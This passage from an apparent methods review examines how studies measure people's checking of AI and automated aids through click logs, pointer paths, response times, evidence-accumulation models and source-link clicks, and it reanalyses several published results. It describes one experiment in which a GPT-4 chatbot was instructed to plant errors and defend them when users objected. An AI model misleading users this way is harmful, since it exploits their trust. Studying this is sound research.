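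In a later experiment, people chose between apartments or gambles. Those with an open display were again faster and looked back at items more often, but this time they examined a smaller share of the information than people who had to open boxes. Hiding information therefore seems to discourage second looks, but it may raise or lower the share of items people examine. Discouraging second looks is a problem for research on checking, because a second look at a reading that contradicts the aid is one of the better signs that a person has noticed the contradiction. On an information board, the same person may rely on memory instead of looking again.

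None of these experiments gave people a recommendation. The effort of opening boxes might matter more when an aid does, because people can then choose without opening any, whereas someone choosing a phone without advice has to open at least a few.

The information in an opened box may not influence the choice. In the first phone experiment, students described their decision rules precisely enough for a computer to apply them, and the rules predicted 73% of the choices. Yet in two thirds of the trials, students opened at least one more box about a phone that their rule had already eliminated. They may have wanted an overview, or they may not have followed the rule they later described.

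The objection is weaker when people's ordinary software also hides details. A recruiter who has to click on a name to see a CV makes the same small effort in the office as in the laboratory, so a click log can record normal checking behaviour.

### Warning recruiters about errors

For *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) built a hiring dashboard of this kind. Its start page listed ten applicants with an AI's assessment of each and a few keywords from their CVs. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile with their education, work experience and personality traits. From there, participants could open the transcript of a chatbot interview and detail pages on each of these areas.

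The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, selected and ranked five of the ten applicants for a marketing job, then did the same for a job managing a psychosocial facility. They had up to ten minutes for each task. In both tasks, the AI overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only in the applicants' profiles and detail pages.

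The researchers randomly assigned participants to three sets of instructions. The control group of 28 received a description of the dashboard. A second group of 33 also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group of 32 read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the AI's assessment, and that they would have to explain their choices.

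The table gives averages for the first task, with standard deviations for the times in brackets.

| First task | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on profiles | 234 (185) | 121 (145) | 207 (164) |
| Seconds on detail pages | 48 (77) | 74 (62) | 55 (67) |
| Seconds on transcripts | 27 (38) | 36 (42) | 24 (27) |
| Clicks on profiles | 27.5 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
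| Clicks on detail pages | 12.5 | 22.1 | 14.5 |
| Profiles visited | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| Detail pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Transcripts visited | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Whether the warning made people check more depends on the measure. People who read it spent about half as long on the profiles as the control group but about 55% longer on the detail pages. In total, they spent 231 seconds on pages beyond the start page, 25% less than the control group's 310 seconds, but they visited about 26 of these pages, compared with 17. They may have skimmed the profiles to reach the details sooner, which could be better checking, or they may have clicked through many pages while reading less on each.

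In several cells, the standard deviation is at least as large as the average. Since nobody can spend less than zero seconds on a page, this suggests that many people spent little time there and a few spent a great deal. The 95% confidence interval for the 26 extra seconds on detail pages, calculated from the printed figures, runs from about 10 seconds less to 62 seconds more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

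Kupfer and colleagues found that in the first task the groups differed significantly in pages visited (F = 3.59, p = .03), but not in time (F = 1.20, p = .18) or clicks (F = 2.69, p = .07). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The warned group opened 6.9 more detail pages than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.1).

The published test result for time doesn't fit the printed averages. The test for the profiles alone, recalculated from the averages and standard deviations, gives F ≈ 4.0 and p ≈ .02, which would be significant. One of the figures may be a misprint. For example, if the warned group had spent 221 seconds on the profiles instead of 121, the three groups would have been similar, which would fit the published test. The most striking difference in the table may therefore not be real, and the count of detail pages is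 safer evidence that the warning changed what people did.

In the second task, the warned group spent longer on the transcripts (32 seconds compared with 15), clicked on them more and opened more of them, all with p = .04. These three measures capture much the same behaviour, and nobody could have found the planted errors in the transcripts. A task analysis like the one for AutoCAMS would have classed the profiles or detail pages as necessary and given no credit for opening the transcripts.

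Telling people that they were responsible did not significantly change what they opened, even though they were also told to verify the assessment. So an instruction to check wasn't enough by itself. The warning may have worked better because it gave people a reason to expect errors, but no group in the experiment read about errors without also being told to check.

The other half of the experiment varied the start page. Some participants saw one overall score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the start page (in the first task, 106 seconds compared with 181) but behaved much the same on the deeper pages. Time on the start page is a poor measure of verification, because that page consists mainly of the AI's own output and three ratings take longer to read than one.

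### Did more clicks lead to better choices?

People who looked at more applicant data tended to choose better. The number of detail pages visited correlated with the number of suitable applicants selected at 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. Time on the profiles correlated with it at 0.39 and 0.35. The correlations for the transcripts were weaker, between 0.12 and 0.23, as expected if the transcripts contained no evidence of the errors.

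This doesn't establish that opening more pages improved the choices, because conscientious participants may both open more pages and think harder. Random assignment to the warning offers a better test. The warning led people to open more detail pages in the first task, so the warned group should have chosen better if those pages help. The warned group selected an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five and the control group selected 4.10, but the difference was not significant.

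The experiment was too small to show whether the extra pages helped, though. Judging from the correlation and the spread of the scores, we would expect 6.9 extra detail pages to go with about 0.25 more suitable applicants. The observed difference was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7, which is consistent with the expected benefit but also with no effect. In the second task, the warned group did slightly worse than the control group (4.39 compared with 4.46). All groups averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement.

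The warned group rated its own decisions higher (4.26 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale). But two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the assessments unchecked, so the rating partly measures how much people thought they had checked.

Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four participants who were unusually fast in both tasks, a common way to remove people who aren't taking part seriously. In a study of uncritical acceptance, however, a person who takes the AI's top five and finishes at once may be showing the behavior under study. Reporting the results with and without these four participants would show how much the exclusion affects them.

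### The path of the pointer

Researchers can also record the mouse pointer on a display that hides nothing. They mainly use three kinds of measure:

- Curvature: how far the pointer's path bends away from a straight line to the button the person finally clicks.
- Hesitation: pauses and changes of direction on the way.
- Hovering: how long the pointer rests over an item without a click.

Researchers can measure the curvature of a pointer's path by its maximum deviation from the straight line to the button, or by the ratio of the path's length to the length of that line. Suppose that "accept" is at the top left of the screen and "reject" at the top right. Karin's pointer starts at the bottom centre, 500 pixels from "accept". It moves 250 pixels straight up, then turns left and travels 335 pixels to the button. Its maximum deviation, at the turn, is 150 pixels. Its path is 585 pixels long, so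 the ratio is 1.17. If Jonas moves straight to "accept", his deviation is zero and his ratio is 1.

Researchers would usually infer that Karin felt some pull towards rejecting the advice. That would be evidence that she doubted it, but not that she checked it, because she may have hesitated without looking at any raw data. Someone who checked everything before touching the mouse would move as directly as Jonas. A path may also bend because of an awkward wrist movement or a badly placed button, so researchers usually need many trials with the buttons in fixed positions.

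Hovering is closer to a measure of access, since people sometimes point at what they read. But the pointer doesn't always follow the eyes. In the study by Chang and colleagues, it followed them much less closely on short chatbot answers than on long ones.

### Working with a chatbot that has planted errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of uncritical acceptance in a broader record of mouse and keyboard activity. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying and pasting, the distance and duration of mouse movements, and any period of more than three seconds without input. The researchers did not analyse the curvature of mouse paths.

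The researchers recruited 77 people from two universities. Participants worked on their own computers, with the task on the left of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 on the right. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include particular errors and to defend them if anyone objected. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, except the quiz, which had two rounds of 15 minutes each.

| Task | Planted errors | Score for accepting errors | What participants could check against |
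|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | a wrong ranking with plausible reasons | how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it | their own knowledge |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered details | share of the 11 in the summary | the article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices | share of the 20 in the plan | the web |

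Participants did significantly worse on the survival quiz with the chatbot than without it, so its errors affected their answers. But the scores for the other two tasks also depend on how much a person wrote. Someone who submits a very short summary can retain only a few of the 11 altered details, even if they verified nothing. For the quiz, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the participant least affected by the chatbot got 0 and the most affected got 1, so a 0 doesn't mean that the chatbot had no influence.

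After discarding incomplete logs, Liu and colleagues had 62 logs for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. A neural network compressed each window into 64 numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped windows with similar numbers. The researchers read typical sequences from the clusters, compared them with participants' own accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

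| Pattern | People who accepted more errors | People who accepted fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task first (summary, trip) | – | scrolled through the task page near the start |
| Returning to the chatbot (quiz) | went back to its answer for each item they ranked | read its answer, then ranked the items by themselves |
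| Locating and editing text (summary) | scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | placed the cursor precisely and made small changes |
| Pausing before a prompt (quiz) | stopped on the task page, then typed and deleted text on the chatbot page | – |

Two of these patterns, pasting more and editing less, are close to the outcome they are supposed to indicate. The score counts false details in the final text, and anyone who pastes a whole paragraph from the chatbot keeps its errors unless they correct them. People who paste more and edit less would therefore be expected to retain more errors. With an accurate chatbot, the same behaviour might be efficient, and the log would look the same whether or not the person had verified the paragraph before pasting it.

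Reading the task page means different things in different tasks. In the summary task, the page contained the article, so scrolling through it meant opening the raw data. In the trip task, it contained instructions, and the facts needed to check the chatbot were elsewhere on the web. None of the five patterns describes people searching the web, although that was the most direct way to verify the travel information.

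The pause before a prompt resembles careful checking. Participants who paused asked, for example, why salt tablets would be useful, or objected that there is no air on the moon. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me" after they had discussed their disagreement. These participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but they took their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the error. An aid's defence of its answer is not raw data, because it isn't independent of the aid. A researcher who counted follow-up questions as verification would have classed these participants as careful.

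Pauses are also hard to interpret. Three seconds without input may mean that a person is thinking, reading or looking at their phone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct record of what participants were thinking. They asked people in pilot tests to think aloud, but some stopped talking when unsupervised, and supervision added to the mental effort of the task.

### From 154 clusters to five patterns

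The clustering produced 154 clusters of windows. Liu and colleagues set aside some of the data as a test set and kept a cluster only if its average score for accepting errors was similar in both parts of the data. The difference had to be non-significant and less than 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. Of the 54 clusters that remained, 18 had scores significantly higher or lower than the rest of the data, and the five patterns are based mainly on those 18.

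Because the windows overlap, they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. A 15-minute log contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. Sixty logs therefore yield about 50,000 windows but only 60 scores, since every window from one person's task is given the same score.

The significance tests appear to treat the windows as separate observations. If seven people each contributed 30 windows to a cluster, the test would use 210 observations but only seven different scores. This would underestimate the standard error by a factor of about √30, or 5.5, and could make a difference significant when seven people provide little evidence for it. The tests should compare people, using one value for each.

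The filtering also relies on finding no significant difference between two parts of the data, which doesn't show that they are alike, especially in a small cluster, where even a large difference may not be significant. The researchers used the test set to decide which clusters to keep, so it can't independently confirm them. That would require data from people who weren't used in the selection.

The researchers interpreted the clusters only after finding them. They linked pasting without editing to fast, intuitive thinking and careful editing to slower, analytical thinking, and quoted participants whose accounts agreed. This is plausible, but time pressure could produce the same behaviour. The researchers had adjusted the tasks so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish in time, and had told them to use it. Someone who pasted whole paragraphs may have decided there was no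 time to check them.

Liu and colleagues say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts who will accept errors, but they suggest that software could respond to the patterns as they occur, for instance by highlighting names and numbers when someone repeatedly pastes from a chatbot. To test whether this would reach the people who would accept errors, researchers could set a rule in advance, such as five pastes in a minute without an edit, and apply it to new participants. They would need to include some tasks on which the chatbot is right, to see how often the rule flags people who have already checked the text.

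## What the time before accepting can and cannot show

If a program records when an output appeared and when the person accepted it, researchers can calculate how long the decision took without hidden boxes or an eye tracker. This makes time the easiest process measure to collect, but people can be fast or slow for many reasons, only some of which relate to checking.

### When the clock starts and stops

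Suppose an alarm and a diagnosis appear on Karin's screen together. She reads the message for 3 seconds, the tank level for 5 and the flow for 6, then spends 4 seconds finding the repair in a menu and sending the order. She has ordered the wrong repair, and she sends the right order 50 seconds after the alarm.

| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Karin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | a text comes into view | the person turns to something else | 3 s |
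| Time per item | the person opens a piece of raw data | it closes or the person turns away | (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 s |
| Verification time | the output or its alarm appears | the person first accepts or rejects the output | 18 s |
| Fault identification time | the alarm appears | the person sends the correct order | 50 s |

Only 11 of the 18 seconds went to raw data. Manzey and colleagues recorded both verification time and fault identification time, which differ whenever someone's first order is wrong. A student who immediately sends a wrong order has a very short verification time but may have a very long fault identification time.

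Psychologists more often measure response time, from the appearance of a case to the final answer. This is the same as verification time if the advice appears together with the case. If the person has to answer alone before seeing the advice, response time also includes the work on that first answer, which cannot have been verification.

Many researchers compare how long people take to respond when they agree with the aid and when they disagree. If disagreeing takes longer, people may be weighing the advice against the data, or the cases they disagree on may be harder. A fair comparison therefore also needs similar cases without advice.

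### Does accepting quickly mean not thinking?

Jonas accepts a diagnosis after two seconds, and his supervisor concludes that he did not think about it. The argument is roughly this:

1. Judging whether a diagnosis is right takes a certain minimum time.
2. Jonas accepted the diagnosis in less time than that.
3. Therefore he accepted it without judging whether it was right.

Sometimes a researcher can establish the minimum time a full check takes. If a full check requires three hidden readings, and nobody can open and read one in less than a second, then a person who accepts two seconds after the diagnosis appears has not done a full check in that time.

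Above that limit, the minimum depends on the person and the case. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people judge whether pairs of simulated aircraft would pass too close to each other, sometimes with advice from an aid. From the first session to the second, the average time for a correct answer with the aid fell from 2.61 to 1.95 seconds. Accuracy over the whole experiment rose from 84% to 88%. The participants became faster because they became better at the task. People can also be faster without practice when the case is easy.

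Jonas may also have done his thinking before the timing began. If he was already watching the tank level and had concluded that a valve was leaking, he needs only a moment to see that the aid agrees with him.

A quick acceptance is still some evidence that a person did not check. Suppose that 30% of acceptances are unchecked, and that 80% of the unchecked acceptances and 20% of the checked ones take less than five seconds. Then 24% of all acceptances are fast and unchecked, and 14% are fast and checked. Of the fast acceptances, 24/38, or 63%, are unchecked. A supervisor who reprimanded people for every acceptance under five seconds would be wrong more than a third of the time.

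Slow acceptances are also hard to interpret. A person may take longer because the readings contradict the aid, because they don't understand the display, or because they were interrupted. In studies of language models, a long reading time may only mean that the answer was long. Extra time also doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) describe a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues. People in that study spent more time on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, but were less accurate on those cases than on the others.

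### Models that use speed and accuracy together

Evidence-accumulation models are an attempt to explain people's choices and their response times at once. In one of the most common, the diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence moment by moment, and a running total moves up or down. When the total reaches an upper boundary, the person accepts the advice, and when it reaches a lower one, they reject it. The model has four main parameters:

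- Drift rate: how quickly the total moves, on average, towards the answer that the evidence supports.
- Boundary separation: the distance between the two boundaries. A cautious person has a large one, because they want more evidence before deciding.
- Starting point: where the total stands before any evidence arrives. If it is closer to "accept", the person leans towards accepting from the outset.
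- Non-decision time: the time needed to take in the display and press the key.

If the total starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit after one second, then

share of correct decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−drift × boundary separation))

mean decision time = boundary separation / (2 × drift) × tanh(drift × boundary separation / 2)

When the drift is zero, the mean decision time is the square of the boundary separation divided by four.

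Suppose Karin and Jonas make quick judgments of this kind. Karin has a drift of 1 and a boundary separation of 2. She is right in 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 88% of cases and takes tanh(1) = 0.76 seconds on average. Jonas learns nothing from the display, so his drift is 0. With a boundary separation of 1.75, he takes an average of 1.75²/4 = 0.77 seconds and is right half the time. If both need another 0.4 seconds to see the display and press a key, their average response times are almost identical, at 1.16 and 1.17 seconds, even though Karin is using the evidence and Jonas is guessing.

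The model is more useful when we look at times and choices together, and separate correct advice from wrong advice. The next table compares a careful person, who has Karin's values, to four people who each differ from her in one respect.

| Person | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Mean decision time, advice correct | Mean decision time, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 88% | 12% | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |
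| Takes in less from the raw data (drift 0.5) | 73% | 27% | 0.92 s | 0.92 s |
| Settles for less evidence (boundary separation 1) | 73% | 27% | 0.23 s | 0.23 s |
| Leans towards accepting (starts three quarters of the way up) | 97% | 36% | 0.44 s | 0.79 s |
| Uses only the aid's message (drift 1 towards "accept" in every case) | 88% | 88% | 0.76 s | 0.76 s |

The person who takes in information more slowly and the person who accepts on less evidence make the same number of errors, but the first takes four times as long. A researcher who looked only at errors could not tell whether to improve the display or to ask people to be more cautious.

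The person who leans towards accepting takes an average of 0.42 seconds to accept and 0.99 seconds to reject, whether the advice is right or wrong. Yet this person takes in the raw data at the same rate as the careful person. Someone can therefore agree faster than they disagree because they are biased towards the aid, even though they process the data just as well.

When the aid is right, the person who uses only its message makes the same choices as the careful person and takes the same time. Even a model that uses all the information in the response times cannot tell the two apart without some trials on which the aid is wrong.

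An aid could also bias the drift by adding a little to the evidence for its answer at every moment. A head start matters most in quick decisions, because later evidence can outweigh it. A bias in the drift keeps adding up, so it affects slow decisions too. If wrong acceptances cluster among a person's fastest responses, a head start is therefore the more likely explanation.

### Aided decisions about aircraft

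Researchers fit such a model by finding the parameter values that best reproduce a person's choices and the whole distribution of their response times. This requires many decisions from each person. Each of the 24 participants in the aircraft experiment made 2,400, half with the aid and half without. The aid was right 90% of the time, so each participant received 120 pieces of wrong advice. Participants had eight seconds per decision and earned more for accuracy. Accepting wrong advice lowered the reward much more than rejecting correct advice did.

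Strickland and colleagues compared the aided decisions with decisions about similar pairs of aircraft without advice.

| Decisions | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy without | Mean time of correct answers with advice | Mean time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Correctly disagreeing with wrong advice took almost half a second longer than judging similar aircraft alone. Because the aircraft were similar, harder cases can't explain the delay. Agreeing with correct advice took about as long as deciding alone, so the aid didn't save people time, although it did make them more accurate.

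Unlike the diffusion model, their model has a separate total for each answer, and the answer whose total first reaches a threshold is chosen. The aid can speed up the total for the answer it recommends or slow down the total for the other one. With separate totals, slowing down one answer can't trigger the other, so if that is all the aid does, the person still needs evidence from the aircraft to decide.

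In the fitted model, the aid mainly slowed the opposing answer. It also sped up the recommended answer, but that effect was only two to three times as large as the uncertainty in its estimate, compared with about 10 to 13 times for the slowing. The model's thresholds, which set how much evidence people need before answering, were nearly the same with and without the aid. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version in which people processed the advice first and then started closer to the recommended answer, but found no support for that version.

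These results suggest that participants kept processing the aircraft while using the advice, which is a different problem from accepting advice without reading it. Using the advice still made them miss about 16 percentage points more of the cases where it was wrong. Those who gained most from correct advice also tended to lose the most accuracy when it was wrong (r = 0.79), as we would expect if both effects came from how much weight they gave the advice.

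People may rely more directly on an aid that is nearly always right. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, fitted an accumulation model to the same kind of task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but they counted the more reliable aid's advice itself as evidence for the recommended answer. Those who did this more tended to report more trust in the aid.

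These models would be hard to apply to the life-support simulation. They describe a single judgment that takes a second or two, whereas Karin's check takes several clicks and a search through a menu. She also receives one wrong diagnosis, not 120. For smaller studies, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern in their table: higher accuracy when the advice is correct, and lower accuracy and slower responses when it is wrong. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the person in the earlier table who leans towards accepting is also slower when the advice is wrong.

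### Time that people choose and time they are given

When people choose how long to take, their time depends partly on what they find, as it did for the students who slowed down when the readings contradicted AFIRA. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the time at random. They then learn what happens when people have more or less time, but not whether a person who took a long time was checking.

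In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set the time in this way to study anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether a school student would pass a class, and told them that an AI was 85% accurate. The workers then saw the AI's prediction for 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and could not move on early. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases they expected the workers to be able to judge for themselves.

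Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other 28 cases they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had, so the extra time did not just make them more likely to disagree with any prediction. The estimated effect is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope that corresponds to a rise of 1.5 to 27 percentage points over the 15 extra seconds.

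Only 15 of the 47 said that they frequently used all the time they had, so the time available doesn't show how much time people used. The recorded response time stopped at the last click on an answer, so it left out any later thinking that didn't change the answer.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Others had about 17.5 seconds for every case. The table shows how often participants were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

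| Group | Seconds for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 17.5 | 36.4% |
| More time when confidence was low | 25 | 37.5% |
| More time, and told that confidence was low | 25 | 43.8% |

If the slope from the first experiment had held here, 7.5 extra seconds would have raised the score by about 7.5 points, but it rose by 1.1. People without the AI did far better in the same 25 seconds, so lack of time can't explain why people with the AI did so badly. The group that got both the extra time and information about the AI's confidence did better, but no group got the information without the extra time, so we don't know whether the time contributed anything.

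Swaroop and colleagues put people under time pressure instead. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen, and an AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw timers that recommended 60 seconds per alien but did not enforce the limit. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the timers cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds, and the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they followed rose from 41% to 59%.

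Accepting more of the AI's recommendations was a reasonable way to save time rather than a sign of growing complacency. The accuracy of people with the AI fell only from 77% to 74%. People without it scored 51% under time pressure, and the AI's recommendations alone would have scored 70%.

Time pressure also had a lasting effect. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. People who began without timers sped up when the timers appeared and were still working faster after the timers disappeared. The time a person chooses to take may therefore depend on how rushed they were earlier in the day.

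Having less time doesn't always make people rely more on an aid. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that when people first answered alone and then saw the AI's advice, shortening the time for reconsidering usually reduced reliance. People in a hurry may have kept their first answer. A shorter time also doesn't necessarily mean less processing. In *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied people making risky choices without an aid. They combined a model of those choices with recordings of brain activity and concluded that people under time pressure intensified their computation of what the options were worth.

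Designers can also make people wait for advice. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) investigated whether such a wait helps people judge with an algorithm's help, and they give their main finding in their title, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. Rastogi and colleagues describe the extra time as coming before the prediction appears, so it would not count towards verification time, although people may use it to form their own answer to compare with the advice. But a wait may also make the advice seem better than it is. *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, from Neuroscience News, warns that people who associate slow answers with quality may trust slower systems too much.

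There is only weak evidence that people who choose to answer quickly are the ones who accept errors. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who followed more bad recommendations were faster on average, but the printed correlations, −0.04 with timers and −0.02 without, are too small to match the p-values beside them. With the 138 people implied by the test, a correlation of −0.04 would give a p-value of about .64, not the reported .0008. A p-value of .0008 would require a correlation of about −0.28, and even then differences in speed would account for only about 8% of the variation in how often people followed bad recommendations.

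### An aid that waits before it acts

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, which compared three automated aids. One guided the operator through the search for a fault. Another displayed a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The most automated aid also carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it, and operators who used it spent more time checking its diagnoses than the others did. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that freeing people from the repair work had enabled them to examine the fault.

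But that aid always waited for a fixed interval before acting, so checking during the interval did not delay the repair. Operators with the other aids had to carry out the repair themselves, so any time they spent checking delayed it. Manzey and colleagues point out that this difference in time pressure, together with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret.

The interval also makes verification time harder to measure. If operators can accept by doing nothing, no click records when they decided. Everyone who accepts has the same verification time, the length of the interval, whether or not they studied the readings. Only a record of which readings they opened can distinguish those who checked from those who did not.

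That record partly supports Lorenz and colleagues, since it suggests that the operators did use the time to look at the readings. When the support failed completely, on 10% of trials, their fault identification times also increased less than those of operators who had been receiving a diagnosis and a recommended repair, so the checking may have helped them. It is unclear whether they checked because they had less work or because they had to wait.

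In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, operators could confirm the most automated aid's plan without waiting, and they accepted its diagnoses faster than operators with the simplest aid accepted theirs. This suggests that the wait mattered, although the later experiment also differed in other ways. A direct test would give half the operators with each aid the same compulsory wait. If operators with the most automated aid still checked more, the wait could not be the reason.

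### Skewed times, idle time and outliers

Response times have a lower limit but no natural upper one, so most are fairly short, and a few very long ones can dominate an average. Suppose Jonas accepts nine diagnoses after 4 seconds each and a tenth after 184 seconds, because he took a phone call. Karin takes 16 seconds over each of nine diagnoses and 76 seconds over the tenth, because the readings contradict the aid and she rechecks them. Both average 22 seconds. Their medians, 4 and 16 seconds, give a better idea of how they usually work, but don't reflect the extra time Karin took when the readings contradicted the aid.

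Researchers often delete extreme times instead. One common rule removes any time more than three standard deviations above the mean. It cannot remove the time that includes Jonas's phone call, because one very long time also raises the standard deviation, and no value among ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above their mean. A fixed limit of 60 seconds would remove that time, but also Karin's time on the diagnosis where she caught the error.

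Researchers can use the click log to help decide which long times to keep. Jonas's log has three minutes with no input, while Karin's shows that she reopened the readings. If the display hides nothing, however, the log will have the same gap whether someone is studying the gauges or has left the room.

Deleting very short times can remove the people a study is about, as in the study of recruiters. Strickland and colleagues discarded responses under 0.2 seconds, which are too fast to be a reaction to the display and made up 0.03% of the total. Swaroop and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than three seconds on at least three questions, or who seemed distracted on one question. These rules removed 12 people from the larger experiment. Someone who answers in just under three seconds has not had time to solve the puzzle, but could have accepted the AI's recommendation without checking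 it.

Strickland and colleagues also compared their model with the fastest tenth, the median and the slowest tenth of response times. These three points show more than an average does. The fastest responses should get faster if an aid leads people to accept some outputs unread, and the slowest should get slower if people stop to resolve contradictions. When both happen, the average may not change.

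## Source checks on answers from language models

Many chatbots put links to web pages beside the claims in their answers. A person can open one of these pages or search for the information elsewhere. Either action is a source check if the person does it to test the answer, but a browser can record only that the person did it, not why.

Logs also contain other events that researchers sometimes treat as checking.

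| Event | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | the pointer rested on a link, which may have opened a preview | whether the person looked at the preview, and whether it contained any evidence |
| Click | the person opened the page | whether they read it |
| Time on the source | how long the page was in front of them | which part they read, and why |
| Independent search | the person looked for information outside the answer | whether they were testing the answer or had moved on to something else |
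| Follow-up question | the person asked the chatbot for more | whether they compared its reply with anything independent |

Hovering over a link does not count as a source check if the preview shows only the page's title, which rarely contains the evidence. Asking a follow-up question does not count either, because the reply comes from the same chatbot, but it can get the chatbot to provide sources that people can then check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, which often gave no sources unless asked. At first, participants received sources in 17 of 48 attempts. After the researchers showed them examples of useful prompts, including a request for sources, participants received sources in 30 of 47 attempts.

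Participants checked sources in 30 of these 95 attempts (32%). Only 47 of the attempts produced sources, so participants checked them in 64% of the attempts where they could.

### Ten claims and two clicks

The rate also depends on whether researchers count answers, links or claims. Suppose Karin asks a chatbot about visiting a museum. The answer contains ten claims that she could check, such as the opening hours and the entrance fee. Eight of the claims have a link each, but the links lead to only five pages because some pages support more than one claim.

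Karin clicks two links. The first page supports two of the claims, but she reads only the passage about the entrance fee. She closes the second page, which supports one claim, without reading anything.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one source opened | 1/1 | 100% |
| Cited pages opened | 2/5 | 40% |
| Claims whose cited page she opened | 3/10 | 30% |
| Links clicked | 2/8 | 25% |
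| Claims she compared with a source | 1/10 | 10% |

The rate per answer is the easiest to compute, but it tends to rise with the number of links. If a person has a 5% chance of opening each link, independently of the others, they will open at least one source for about 10% of answers with two links and 40% of answers with ten. A chatbot that provides more links would therefore seem to have more careful users.

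A rate per claim is closer to sampling completeness, but researchers have to divide every answer into claims and decide which ones a careful person would check. If Karin only wanted to know the entrance fee, checking 10% of the claims may have been enough.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded hovers and clicks while 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots. They asked the students to judge the accuracy of each answer but gave no instructions about the references. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively.

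How much checking the 12% figure represents depends on whether it is a share of references or of answers. In the researchers' own tests, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked on 12% of references, they opened about 1.1 per answer. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%.

Ouyang and Narechania treat hovering as light inspection and clicking as deep verification. But a hover can be accidental, and a student may click a link and leave the page at once.

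### What people gained when they clicked

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a response to each question from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, though the researchers did not tell participants this. Half included an explanation, and half included three links.

The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and taken the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. They found that the linked pages existed, were relevant and tended to be accurate. They also asked participants not to search the web, so opening a link was the only source check they allowed.

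Each person saw four responses with links, for a total of 1,232. People opened at least one link in 318 of these responses (26%). While 189 people never opened a link, 45 opened at least one in all four responses. Those 45 people made up 15% of the participants but accounted for 57% of the responses in which a link was opened.

Among responses with links, people opened a link about as often when Theta was wrong (154 of 616) as when it was right (164 of 616). The table shows how often people answered the question correctly.

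| Theta's response | No links | Links, none opened | At least one link opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

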